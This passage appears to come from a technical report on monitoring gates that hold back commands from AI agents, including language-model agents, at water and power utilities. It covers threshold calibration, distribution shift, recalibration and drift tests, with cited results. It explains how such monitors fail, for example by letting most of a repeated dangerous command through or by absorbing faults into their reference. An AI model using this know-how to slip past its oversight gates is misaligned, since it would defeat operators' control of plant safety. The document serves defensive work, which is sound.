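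Separate thresholds also let a utility allow more false alarms for the commands where a missed detection would do the most harm. If it can handle 30 false alarms a month, it might allow 20 for commands that could overflow a reservoir and ten for everything else. The nominal false-alarm rate for each class is then its monthly allowance divided by the number of actions in that class per month.

### How many flags are right

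With a threshold that flagged 1% of the acceptable messages, GridAnchor detected 81.4% of the bad ones. In that test, 3.7% of the messages were bad, so the formula from the first section gives about 76% as the share of flags that were right.

The researchers injected those errors at a rate of their own choosing. Suppose a real agent makes one bad proposal in 1,000, and the gate keeps the same two rates. Then

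$$\frac{0.814 \times 0.001}{0.814 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} = 0.075,$$

so only about 7.5% of the flags are right. In a month of 8,640 proposals, the gate would catch seven of the roughly nine bad ones and raise 86 false alarms. How often the agent errs is also the number a utility is least likely to know before it puts the agent into service.

For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08%, or about seven false alarms a month, while detection stayed at 81.4%. Detection would probably fall too, since CURA's detection rate more than halved when its false-alarm budget was cut from 20% to 5%. None of these systems has a measured detection rate at 0.08% or at one false alarm a month, so a utility that sets its threshold that high would need to measure what the gate still catches.

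## How changed operating conditions alter the false-alarm rate

The proof behind the conformal threshold assumes that new acceptable actions are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Other ways of setting a threshold rely on a similar assumption, that acceptable actions will keep scoring as they did before. This assumption tends to fail in working plants because pumps wear, towns grow, and suppliers update their software.

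*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), a study of automated image inspection, restates the assumption as practical conditions. The calibration scores must represent future normal operation, and the calculation that produces the score must not change. A software update that changes this calculation can therefore invalidate a threshold even if nothing in the plant has changed.

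### State, relation and score

The false-alarm rate is an average over the states in which the plant operates:

$$f = \int p(x)\,f(x)\,dx, \qquad f(x) = P\bigl(s(x,a) > \tau \mid x\bigr).$$

$p(x)$ describes how often each state $x$ occurs, and $f(x)$ is the share of acceptable proposals in that state whose score $s$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. A change in operating conditions can affect how often the states occur, which acceptable actions the agent proposes in a given state, or the score the gate computes for the same state and action.

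| Change | Invented example | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and season | In a dry summer, people water their gardens at night, and the reservoir is half empty at 02:00. | State |
| New regime | Pump 1 is out of service for a month, and pump 2 does the work of both. | State and relation |
| Ageing equipment | Pump 2 has worn and needs 65% speed for the flow it used to deliver at 60%. | Relation |
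| Altered network topology | A grid operator closes a switch between two feeders, so a battery's output affects different voltages. | Relation, often state too |
| Replaced sensors | A new level sensor reads 10 centimetres higher than the old one. | Only the score |
| New version of the agent | After an update, the agent does most of its pumping when electricity is cheap. | Relation, then state |

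With the new level sensor, the gate computes a different score for the same state of the water and pump. If the agent relies on the same sensor, it will also pump less than before, which changes the relation between the true level and the command. Some sensor changes barely affect the false-alarm rate. When Bahi and Masrur removed a further 20% of the meter readings on their simulated feeder, GridAnchor's false-alarm rate was 4.91% at a nominal 5%, probably because most of its residuals don't use those meters.

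The updated agent immediately issues different commands in familiar states, which changes the relation between states and commands. Within a day, those commands also change the reservoir level, so the plant enters states that the old version rarely produced.

A change in the state alone has little effect on a gate that scores the action given the state. Suppose summer demand at the pumping station settles one standard deviation above the yearly average, and the agent responds to demand as before. With normally distributed data, a gate that scores state and action jointly now flags 4.0% of acceptable commands instead of 1%, while a gate that scores only the action given the state stays at 1%. This no longer holds where the model of the usual action is wrong. If the pumps reach full speed on the hottest evenings, acceptable speeds fall below the straight line fitted to milder weather, and the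 second gate's scores for them rise too.

Ageing is hard to account for because it is slow and normal. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for language-model agents that plan maintenance, calibrates on whole equipment histories. If these include machines near the end of their lives, the monitor treats the unusual readings of a worn but sound machine as normal. The histories must resemble later use in their mix of operating regimes and pattern of wear. A 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 of them, more than a waterworks with three pumps will have of its own.

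Unlike conventional controllers, language-model agents also face changes in the wording and format of their inputs. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that checks software agents' replies by text similarity. On the calibration data, it flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two language models. With new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%).

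Chance can't explain this, since zero alerts in 192 independent cases would be unlikely at any true rate above about 1.5%. The templates and formats changed together, so the test doesn't show which was responsible. The calibrated threshold also cut detections for one model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. The test didn't involve a plant, but a utility makes a similar change when it rewrites its agent's instructions or changes the layout of its data feed.

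### How far a shift moves the rate

Let $e$ be the deviation of a proposed speed from the usual speed in the current state, in standard deviations of the calibration data. If $e$ is normally distributed, a gate that flags every $e$ above 2.576 or below −2.576 has a false-alarm rate of 1%. After a change, acceptable proposals have a mean of $\delta$ and a standard deviation of $k$ on the same scale. The new rate is

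$$f(\delta,k) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.576-\delta}{k}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{-2.576-\delta}{k}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

If acceptable speeds used to have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the worn pump's move from 60% to 65% is a shift of $\delta = 1$. The false-alarm rate becomes $1 - \Phi(1.576) + \Phi(-3.576)$, or 5.8%. The table gives this result and two others for an agent that proposes one action every five minutes. The last column is for a gate with a threshold of 3.855, which originally gave one false alarm a month.

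| Change in acceptable proposals | Rate at a nominal 1% | False alarms a day | False alarms a month, if the gate started with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.9 | 1 |
| Mean higher by one standard deviation | 5.8% | 17 | 19 |
| Spread 1.5 times as large | 8.6% | 25 | 88 |
| Spread half as large | 0.00003% | One in 37 years | Practically none |

A shift of half a standard deviation is enough to double the 1% false-alarm rate. A shift of one standard deviation together with a spread 1.5 times as large raises it to 15.5%, a bigger increase than the two separate increases added together. The last column shows that the rate grows by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies a 1% rate by about six but a rate of one false alarm a month by 19, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out so quickly.

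A shifted mean also reduces detection. Suppose the agent sometimes errs by proposing speeds that average three standard deviations below the usual speed, with the normal spread around that average. Before the pump wore out, the gate caught 66% of these errors. Afterwards the usual speed is one standard deviation higher, so the errors average only two standard deviations below the old mean, which the gate still uses. It now catches 28% of them and raises six times as many false alarms as before.

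The narrower spread is easy to overlook because nobody complains about too few false alarms. It could arise if the agent runs the pumps more steadily than the operators did. Errors that average two old standard deviations above the usual speed are now four new standard deviations above it, so they should stand out. But if the spread of the errors has also halved, the old threshold catches only 12% of them. A threshold of 1.288 old standard deviations, which restores the 1% false-alarm rate, would catch 92%. A false-alarm rate far below the target is therefore a reason to check the gate.

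### When the average looks right

An overall rate of 1% can be the average of two very different rates. Suppose that all pumps are available 90% of the time and one is under repair for the rest. If the gate flags 0.2% of acceptable commands in ordinary operation and 8.2% during repairs, the overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.2\% + 0.1 \times 8.2\% = 1.0\%.$$

If deviations are normally distributed, this happens when the spread during repairs is about 1.8 times the spread in ordinary operation. In a month of 8,640 acceptable proposals, the gate raises about 16 false alarms in ordinary operation and 71 during repairs. Operators therefore get most of their false alarms when they are already busy with a broken pump. In ordinary operation, the threshold is higher than a 1% rate requires, so the gate misses errors it could have caught. GridAnchor's threshold, which was shared across different kinds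 of value, had the same fault.

The mix of regimes can also change. If a pump is under repair for 30% of the following year, the overall rate rises to 2.6%, or about 225 false alarms a month, even though the rate within each regime stays the same. An engineer who looks only at the total might suspect a faulty sensor or a bad update to the agent. Separate counts for each regime would show that only the mix had changed.

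### A bound for any kind of change

The arithmetic so far depends on the normal distribution. A more general bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let $P$ be the distribution of acceptable cases during calibration and $Q$ their distribution afterwards. Then

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \sup_A \lvert P(A)-Q(A)\rvert .$$

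For a given threshold, "the score exceeds the threshold" is one such event. Call it $F$. The false-alarm rate was $P(F)$ and is now $Q(F)$, so

$$Q(F) = P(F) + \bigl[Q(F)-P(F)\bigr] \le P(F) + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

The new false-alarm rate is at most the old rate plus the distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$. This bound holds for every threshold, so it also holds on average over the thresholds that different calibration sets would produce. For a conformal threshold, the average of $P(F)$ is at most the nominal rate $\alpha$, so the average new rate is at most $\alpha + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$. The argument assumes that the new case is independent of the calibration set.

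*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the bound in much the same way. The earlier *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a more general version, in which each calibration case may come from its own distribution and the loss is at most a weighted sum of distances. This version therefore also applies to a plant that was already drifting while engineers recorded the calibration data.

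The bound is most useful when engineers know how much of the time conditions will differ. If the plant will spend 5% of its time in a regime that never occurred during calibration and otherwise run as before, the distance is at most 5%. A 1% false-alarm rate can then rise to no more than 6%, even if the gate flags every command in the new regime. This limit applies to the long-run average, and the gate may well hold back every command while the new regime lasts.

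For other changes, the bound can be very loose. Two normal distributions one standard deviation apart have a distance of 38.3%, so the bound allows a false-alarm rate of 39.3%, but the actual rate was 5.8%. Measuring the distance between the scores instead of the cases tightens the bound, because the gate uses only the score. When the score is the absolute deviation, the distance is 20.7% and the bound is 21.7%.

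*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of the score. This distance is never larger than total variation and is often much smaller, although the two are equal in this example.

Engineers can't calculate the total variation distance from their logs, because estimating it without knowing the two distributions is impractical, according to the 2025 work on optimal transport. But they can use the inequality to find a minimum for the distance from the change in the false-alarm rate. If that rate has risen from 1% to 30%, the distance is at least 29%, and conditions have changed a great deal.

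### From 1% to 80% on water-treatment data

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger jump. They ran five published detectors on recordings from three industrial testbeds: a water-treatment plant, a water-distribution network and HAI, which combines real hardware with simulation. All five detectors monitor plant readings for signs of an attack, and none checks actions that an agent proposes. The results show how far scores can move between two recordings of the same plant, but not how often a gate would hold back commands.

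Each detector produces residuals, such as the difference between predicted and actual readings. The researchers scored the residuals by half their squared Mahalanobis distance from the normal average and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on normal training data. They then applied this threshold to a later recording that contained both normal operation and attacks. The table shows the results for the water-treatment plant. Its last column compares the typical score across the whole recording, including attacks, with the score expected if nothing had changed.

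| Detector | How it models the plant | Normal readings flagged | Attack readings flagged | Typical score, as a multiple of the expected one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | Predicts readings from a learned graph of related sensors | 79.6% | 93.3% | 8,710 |
| FuSAGNet | Combines forecasts and reconstructions | 79.2% | 94.6% | 73 |
| TranAD | Reconstructs readings with a transformer network | 78.3% | 93.4% | 2,150 |
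| NSIBF | Learns the plant's dynamics and filters the readings | 80.3% | 94.1% | 63 |
| GeCo | Derives process models from normal operation | 1.3% | 68.8% | 0.18 |

Four of the detectors would have shown an operator an alarm most of the time. Their high detection rates mean little, because only about one in seven of their flags would have been right, which is not much higher than the share of all readings that came from attacks (about 12%). Nearly nine in ten of GeCo's flags would have been right. In the normally distributed example, a shift of 3.4 standard deviations would raise a 1% false-alarm rate to 80%.

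Shi and colleagues say that their measurement doesn't identify the physical cause. Some of the excess false alarms may be unrelated to the plant, because the same training data was used to fit the normal average and to set the threshold, which makes thresholds too low, as described earlier. But overfitting alone would not explain why GDN's scores on normal readings kept climbing during the later recording, to about 10,000 times the expected value. The four detectors' false-alarm rates are also nearly equal, although their typical scores differ by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the same long stretch of changed operation pushed all four over their thresholds.

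GeCo is steady, but it isn't the best choice everywhere. On the water-distribution network, its scores stayed low too, typically about 0.5% of the expected value, but it had only a 0.675 chance of scoring an attack reading above a normal one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Three of the other detectors had typical scores there of 20 to 80 million times the expected value. A Mahalanobis score can get that high when a quantity that barely moved during training settles at a new level, because the formula divides by that quantity's tiny variance.

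### A good score with the wrong threshold

On HAI, typical scores stayed close to or below the expected value for all five detectors, so nothing seemed to have changed. Shi and colleagues then compared two ways of scoring GDN's residuals on the same 40,171 moments, of which 39,236 were normal. One was the Mahalanobis score, and the other, modelled on GDN's own method, smoothed each sensor's residual and took the largest. This time they set both thresholds using normal data that had been kept out of the fitting, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

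The Mahalanobis score had a 0.890 chance of ranking an attack reading above a normal one, compared with 0.842 for the weaker score. However, its actual false-alarm rate was 2.19%, more than four times the target, while the weaker score's was 0.51%. This amounted to about 860 false alarms, compared with 200. The Mahalanobis score also detected 72.1% of the attack readings, compared with 38.4%. The extra alarms explain only part of this difference, because when the researchers compared both scores at an actual false-alarm rate of 1%, the Mahalanobis score still detected 67.1% of the attack readings and the weaker score 43.3%. A utility in this position would do better to correct the threshold than to switch to the weaker score.

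The typical score looked normal here, but it could not show that the threshold no longer fit, because a threshold depends on the tail of the score distribution, which can shift while the middle stays the same. Among the five recordings in HAI's later data, the same detector's 99th-percentile score for normal readings was 81 in one and 171 in another. A threshold suited to one of these recordings would have been far too low or too high for the other.

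The actual false-alarm rate can be higher or lower than the nominal rate. In another test, the researchers used normal readings from the first two recordings to set a threshold for the Mahalanobis score with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. On the other three recordings, the actual rate was 0.27%. This test excluded readings taken soon after an attack, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 2.19%.

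Shi and colleagues also changed how the score was computed while keeping the readings the same. They added a small trainable component to GDN, which cut its prediction error on normal data by 27.3%, and recomputed the normal average and covariance to match. In one recording, the 99th percentile of the normal scores rose from 171 to between 1,511 and 2,017, depending on the training run, but in another it rose only from 81 to between 99 and 108.

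An engineer who installed this more accurate model but kept the old threshold would get far more false alarms, and no single correction factor would work for all the recordings. The researchers then tested whether regularly updating the reference helps, and got mixed results.

### Moving a gate to another site

A utility with several plants may want to calibrate a gate at one and install it at the others. Bahi and Masrur tried this in simulation by moving GridAnchor from the rural feeder to a semi-urban one with 122 buses and about twice the storage. They kept the trained neural network but recomputed the scales of the residuals from clean records of the new feeder. The false-alarm rate, nominally 5%, was 5.97% with the old calibration set and 5.01% with a new set from the semi-urban feeder.

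One percentage point is a small error compared with those in the water-treatment data. But rescaling the residuals had already removed much of the difference between the feeders, so the result doesn't show that a threshold would work on another feeder without rescaling. The 5.97% is also an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 for the new calibration. A gate from a single run could therefore have missed the target by noticeably more. Bahi and Masrur advise repeating the calibration after any change to the network's topology, the agents or the meters.

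Many utilities will first try a gate on a simulator, which raises the same problem. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, adding the same kinds of artificial disturbance to both. Detectors that did well on the simulator tended to do well on the real data too, but how often they fired did not carry over from one to the other.

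On the simulator, with a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, the classical methods detected six of seven moderately severe disturbances every time. Detection was lower at the real facility, by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance. The detectors again monitored plant data, but the result fits what Shi and colleagues found on HAI. Engineers can use a simulator to choose a scoring method, but should set the threshold using data from the plant itself.

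### Whether to flag harmless change

If a dry summer causes the gate to hold back sound commands, those holds are false alarms, even though the weather has really changed. Seventeen false alarms a day for three months add up to about 1,500. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the study of transition scores described earlier, warns that false positives cause needless shutdowns and lead operators to ignore alerts.

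Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) discuss the question in general terms, without measurements, in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. They distinguish a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same, from a semantic shift, which changes the right response itself. A good system should cope with a covariate shift, so flagging one is controversial. Yet many detectors react more strongly to covariate shifts than to semantic ones. The joint score described above has this weakness, since higher demand alone quadrupled its false-alarm rate.

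One example is an agent that monitors the transfer of liquid hydrogen for leaks. A pressure reading unlike anything in the training data triggers an alert. The operator looks at the agent's reasoning, sees that it has recognised an early sign of a leak and begun a cautious response, and lets it continue. The alert correctly flagged the reading as new, but the agent was not failing. A gate that held back the agent's command would have delayed the response to the leak.

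The reason to flag such changes is that the agent may never have trained on the new conditions, in which case even a command that looks reasonable deserves less trust than usual. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) applies this reasoning to the beam of a particle accelerator. A learned controller adjusts the beam as long as the beam's measured profile resembles the training data. When the profile's Mahalanobis distance grows too large, the system switches to another control method, whether or not the learned controller has made a mistake. Intervening this way is easier to justify when a capable substitute is ready to take over, as in the accelerator, than at a plant where holding a new command leaves the previous one in force.

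For changes in the state, a utility can get most of the benefit without the holds. The gate can send a single report when demand leaves the reference range, so engineers can check whether the agent was trained for it, and still hold only commands that are unusual for the state. This won't work for changes in the relation. Running Pump 2 at 65% instead of 60% gets the same score whether the pump has worn out or the agent has misjudged demand. Flow meter readings can distinguish the two cases, because a worn pump at 65% delivers the flow it used to deliver at 60%, while a sound pump delivers more.

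## Updating the reference and the threshold

A worn pump that needs 65% speed to deliver its old flow will keep causing false alarms until engineers change the gate. Their options range from adjusting the threshold to replacing the whole scoring model. Smaller changes are easier to undo and leave fewer ways for faults to become part of "normal", so the remedies below start with the least intrusive. The evidence consists of proofs, recordings from industrial testbeds and datasets from other fields, and none of it comes from a gate that checks an agent's commands.

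### Separate thresholds for known regimes

If the plant moves between regimes that engineers can name, the gate can switch between separately calibrated thresholds, as it can for different kinds of command. Cases then need to be exchangeable only within a regime. *SPACE* (2026), on forecasting several time series at once, also assumes exchangeability within a regime, and assumes that its test for regime changes will rarely miss a stretch of data that mixes two regimes.

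A gate would usually read the regime from the control system, whose record can be wrong. If a crew isolates pump 1 by hand and the system still lists it as available, the gate applies the wrong threshold. A new regime also starts without any calibration cases. Collecting the minimum number of cases for a 1% false-alarm rate takes just over eight hours, but cases from a single day are too alike to give a reliable threshold. Until there are enough varied cases, an operator can approve the commands, as for start-ups.

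### Reweighting the calibration cases

Demand and weather change gradually, with no clear boundary between regimes. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, keeps every calibration case but gives more weight to those whose conditions have become more common. The weight $w(x)$ is the frequency of state $x$ now divided by its frequency in the calibration set. For a proposal with score $s$ in state $x$, the p-value becomes

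$$p = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,s_i \ge s} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}.$$

If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

In the earlier example, a pump was under repair for 10% of the calibration period and 30% of the following year, which raised the overall false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.6%. Reweighting gives each repair case a weight of 3 and each ordinary case a weight of 0.78. Scores are higher during repairs, so the threshold rises and the overall rate returns to 1%. However, the rate is still about 3.3% during repairs and 0.015% otherwise. Separate thresholds would give 1% in both regimes, so reweighting makes more sense for continuous quantities such as demand.

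Engineers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish recent states from calibration states. This requires many recent sensor readings, but nobody has to judge whether the recent actions were acceptable.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, after making some conditions more common in the test data than in the calibration data. Prediction intervals designed to miss 10% of the outcomes missed 17.8% without weights and 9.2% with the exact weights. The miss rate also varied more between repetitions, because a weighted calibration set behaves like a smaller one. A common estimate of its effective size is

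$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

In the repair example, 1,000 cases are worth about 690. If the pump never came back into service, they would be worth 100.

*KMM-CP* (2026) sets two conditions for this method: the relation between state and action must be unchanged, and the calibration data must cover all the states that now occur. The worn pump breaks the first condition. Each plant state still occurs as often as before, so every weight is 1 and the false alarms continue. A record drought breaks the second because it brings states that are missing from the calibration data, and no weight can make up for missing cases.

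Weighting cases by age requires neither condition. If each case counts 1% less than the next newer one, the gate follows any kind of change. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) applies the general version of the total variation bound to such weights. If the heavily weighted cases resemble the present ones, the false-alarm rate can exceed its target only slightly.

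Giving older cases less weight again makes the calibration set effectively smaller. With weights that add up to $W$, the lowest possible p-value is about $1/(W+1)$. A decay of 1% per case gives a $W$ of 100, which is just enough for a 1% false-alarm rate, and the p-value then depends mostly on the last few hours. For one false alarm a month, the decay has to be so slow that a month-old case still has 37% of the newest one's weight. A gate with a strict threshold therefore adapts slowly. Martinez Gil and colleagues instead use a program that learns the weights, aiming for p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a periodic signal, the learned weights followed the cycle, which suggests that a waterworks judging a command at 02:40 might do better to compare it with past nights than with the past afternoon.

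### A threshold from recent scores

A trailing threshold is a simpler way to follow change. The gate drops its old calibration scores and sets the threshold at, for example, the 99th percentile of the scores from the last 12 hours. This assumes that the coming hours will resemble that window and that the window contains few faults.

Shi and colleagues tried this on the water-treatment recording where four of five detectors had flagged about 80% of normal readings. The table shows the results with a trailing threshold alone and with both a trailing threshold and a reference refitted to recent data.

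| Detector | Normal readings flagged, trailing threshold | Attack readings flagged, trailing threshold | Normal readings flagged, refitted reference | Attack readings flagged, refitted reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 10.4% | 16.4% | 1.3% | 35.1% |
| FuSAGNet | 2.0% | 19.5% | 1.4% | 71.2% |
| TranAD | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| NSIBF | 3.3% | 71.1% | 4.7% | 40.2% |
| GeCo | 0.7% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 5.2% |

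With the trailing threshold alone, NSIBF's false alarm rate fell from 80.3% to 3.3%, and it still detected 71.1% of the attack readings, so the original threshold caused most of its false alarms. GDN needed a new reference as well as the trailing threshold. GeCo did not have a false alarm problem, and the trailing threshold cut its detection rate from 68.8% to 16.2%.

Detection falls because a trailing 99th percentile flags roughly the top 1% of recent scores, whether or not they are normal. Suppose a fault produces similar scores, all higher than any normal score. Once they make up a tenth of the window, which takes 72 minutes in a 12-hour window, the threshold lies within their range and flags only about a tenth of new ones. The water-treatment recording includes a ten-hour attack that accounts for about 70% of the attack readings in this test, so the threshold had plenty of time to rise.

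If a gate receives one proposal every five minutes, a 12-hour window contains only 144 cases, and the gate would compare night-time commands largely with daytime scores. A 14-day window contains 4,032 cases and covers every hour of the day. A persistent fault starts to raise the longer window's 99th-percentile score after 3.4 hours.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Another approach adjusts the nominal false-alarm rate after every decision. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Let $\alpha$ be the target and $\alpha_t$ the level the gate uses for decision $t$, so that it flags a proposal whose p-value is at most $\alpha_t$. The alarm indicator $I_t$ is 1 if the gate flags the proposal and 0 if not. With a step size $\eta$, the next level is

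$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - I_t).$$

Each flag lowers the level a lot, which raises the threshold. Each release raises the level slightly.

The long-run guarantee requires no assumption about the data. If the level falls below 0, the gate flags nothing, so the level has to rise. If it goes above 1, the gate flags everything, so the level has to fall. It therefore stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

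$$\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1 = \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha - I_t),$$

and since the left-hand side is limited in size,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{T\eta}.$$

Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments. For a gate that starts at its 1% target, the bound after 10,000 decisions, or about five weeks, is $0.995/50$, about two percentage points. The proof therefore guarantees only that the gate has flagged between 0% and 3% of proposals by then. The bound takes almost two years to fall to 0.1 points, though the actual rate will often be closer to the target than this worst case. A step of 0.05 would tighten the bound to 0.2 points after 10,000 decisions, but with 1,000 calibration cases, a single flag would prevent any other for the next 81 decisions, or nearly seven hours.

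In a test on stock-market volatility with a target error rate of 10%, the adaptive method stayed close to the target, while a fixed level strayed far from it for some stocks, including during the 2008 financial crisis. In forecasting, the true value soon becomes known, and an interval that misses it is an error by definition. A gate's flag, however, may be correct or mistaken, and the rule counts both the same way.

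This makes the rule loosen the gate during a real fault. Suppose the agent keeps sending the same dangerous command, whose score is higher than all 1,000 calibration scores, giving it a p-value of 0.1%. With a 1% target and a step of 0.005, the gate holds back the first two commands. The level is then 0.01%, too low to flag anything, so the gate releases the next 18. It then holds back one more and releases another 99. If the fault lasts, the gate settles at holding back one dangerous command in a hundred, which matches the 1% target.

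An operator can avoid this by having someone review each flag, counting only false flags as alarms, and making no update when the action was unacceptable. The rule then controls the false-alarm rate, provided that hardly any released actions are bad. But it adapts only as fast as the reviewers work, and the level has to stay frozen while a review is pending.

### Refitting the reference

When the relation between state and action has changed, as with the worn pump, raising the threshold leaves the reference out of date. The gate would accept 65% speed but would also become less sensitive to speeds that are too high or too low. Refitting the averages and covariances instead moves the centre of "normal" to the new usual speed.

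Shi and colleagues tested this on all 15 combinations of their five detectors and three testbeds. Every hour, they refitted the reference to 12 hours of data that ended an hour earlier, with extreme values capped. They skipped the update if more than 20% of the previous hour's scores exceeded a high trailing threshold, but for no more than 24 hours in a row.

They also tested a screen for deciding whether to update at all. It divides a recording into one-hour blocks, takes the median score in each block, and then takes the median of those medians. With $D_t^2$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance at time $t$ and $p$ for the number of residuals, the statistic is

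$$D_{\text{ref}} = \operatorname*{median}_{\text{blocks}}\left[\operatorname*{median}_{t\,\in\,\text{block}}\frac{D_t^2}{p}\right].$$

Short spikes barely affect the screen's value, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which readings were attacks. The recommendation is to keep the reference if the value is below 3 and to consider updating it if the value is above 10. The table shows the average AUC, which is the chance that an attack reading scores higher than a normal one. The last column leaves out GDN, which the researchers had used to choose the limits of 3 and 10.

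| Policy | All 15 combinations | The 12 without GDN |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Always update | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Update only where the screen recommends it | 0.809 | 0.805 |

Updating made results worse in all eight cases where the screen recommended keeping the reference. The largest drop was GeCo's on the water-treatment data, from 0.887 to 0.518. In the seven cases where the screen recommended an update, updating improved four by 0.073 to 0.335 and made three slightly worse. This gives utilities a strong reason not to update on a fixed schedule just because new data have arrived.

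The policy had an unrealistic advantage because the screen used the whole recording, including hours after the first updates. A utility has to decide from past data alone. The limits may also be too loose for a gate. With a single action variable and normally distributed deviations, the median of $D_t^2$ is 0.45. The worn pump raises it to only 1.1, well below 3, even though the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5.8%. Engineers would have to choose limits using their own gate's records.

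The rule also failed to transfer to short batch processes. In recordings from a batch distillation plant, the screen flagged 17 cases for an update. Updating improved results in five, worsened them in eight, and hardly changed them in four. These updates used ten-minute windows, so the test doesn't show whether the batches or the faster updates caused the failure. A batch passes through stages such as heating and distilling, which would make the last ten minutes a poor guide to the next.

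### Retraining the scoring model

Retraining replaces the model that produces the residuals, such as an autoencoder or a neural network that predicts readings. It may be the only option if the plant has new equipment or the old model never learned the relevant relation. It also changes every score, so engineers have to rescore the calibration set and choose a new threshold.

A more accurate model can still be worse at detection, depending on the reference. Shi and colleagues tested a more accurate version of GDN on HAI. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the original model detected 67.1% of the attack readings. The improved model detected 50.4% when they refitted the reference to the improved model's own residuals, but 72.1% when they kept the original model's reference. They did not establish why. Refitting is the more natural choice, so an engineer who didn't compare the two references would probably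 have installed the worse one.

### Signs that recalibration is due

The alarm count is the indicator that takes the least effort to track. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the worn pump raises it from about 20 a week to about 117. With a threshold set for one false alarm a month, the same wear still produces fewer than one alarm a day, and a narrower spread produces no visible change because there were already almost no alarms.

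A conformal test martingale uses every p-value, including those of released actions. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Retrain or not retrain* as a series of bets. If new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, p-values (with ties broken at random) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nobody can expect to make money by betting on where the next will fall. A tester starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each p-value by

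$$f_\epsilon(p) = 1+\epsilon\,(p-0.5).$$

With $\epsilon = -1$, the tester gains when p-values are small, which means that proposals have become more unusual. With $\epsilon = 1$, the tester gains when p-values are large, which happens, for example, after the spread has narrowed. The method divides the capital between these two bets and a reserve that is not bet. Under exchangeability, the chance that the capital ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$, so a tester who raises an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. For the worn pump, a tester who always bet on small p-values would reach 100 after roughly 60 independent proposals.

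The tester's capital shrinks during a long quiet period and then takes a long time to recover. Two standard procedures, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, instead compare the present capital with its earlier values. If their alarm threshold is $c$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $c$ cases. According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), the classical versions of these procedures make strong assumptions about the data before and after the change, and using p-values helps avoid these assumptions.

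Vovk and colleagues tested the method by training models on white wines and then switching to red ones. The median delay in detecting the switch ranged from 27 wines to about 720, depending on the score and the procedure. Scores that kept the sign of the prediction error detected the switch much sooner than those that used only its size. In some runs the capital stopped growing after a while, because the red wines had joined the comparison data and no longer looked unusual. An alarm can therefore fade while the problem remains if nobody acts on it.

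In a plant, successive proposals are too similar for the guarantee to hold. Engineers could instead use one proposal chosen at random from each six-hour period, but collecting the 60 proposals for the worn pump would then take about two weeks.

A martingale of this kind also reacts to harmless changes in the state. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running two tests. The first uses only the inputs, which for a gate would be the plant's state. When it detects a change, the second starts to use weighted p-values. If the weights compensate for the change, the second test doesn't raise an alarm. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting. If only the second does, the relation has probably changed. A utility could use these results to choose between reweighting and refitting.

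On medical survey data with a harmless shift, the ordinary test raised needless alarms and the weighted test did not. When the relation changed, the weighted test detected the change after about 116 cases, compared with 537 for a method that tracks prediction errors directly. The researchers later corrected their main theorem, which lacked an assumption about how the data depend on the past, and say the experiments are unaffected. The experiments used tabular and image data, not data from industrial plants.

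### How faults enter the reference

An agent that misjudges demand can trigger all these indicators, just as a worn pump can. If engineers respond by refitting the reference, the gate will let the same misjudgement through from then on.

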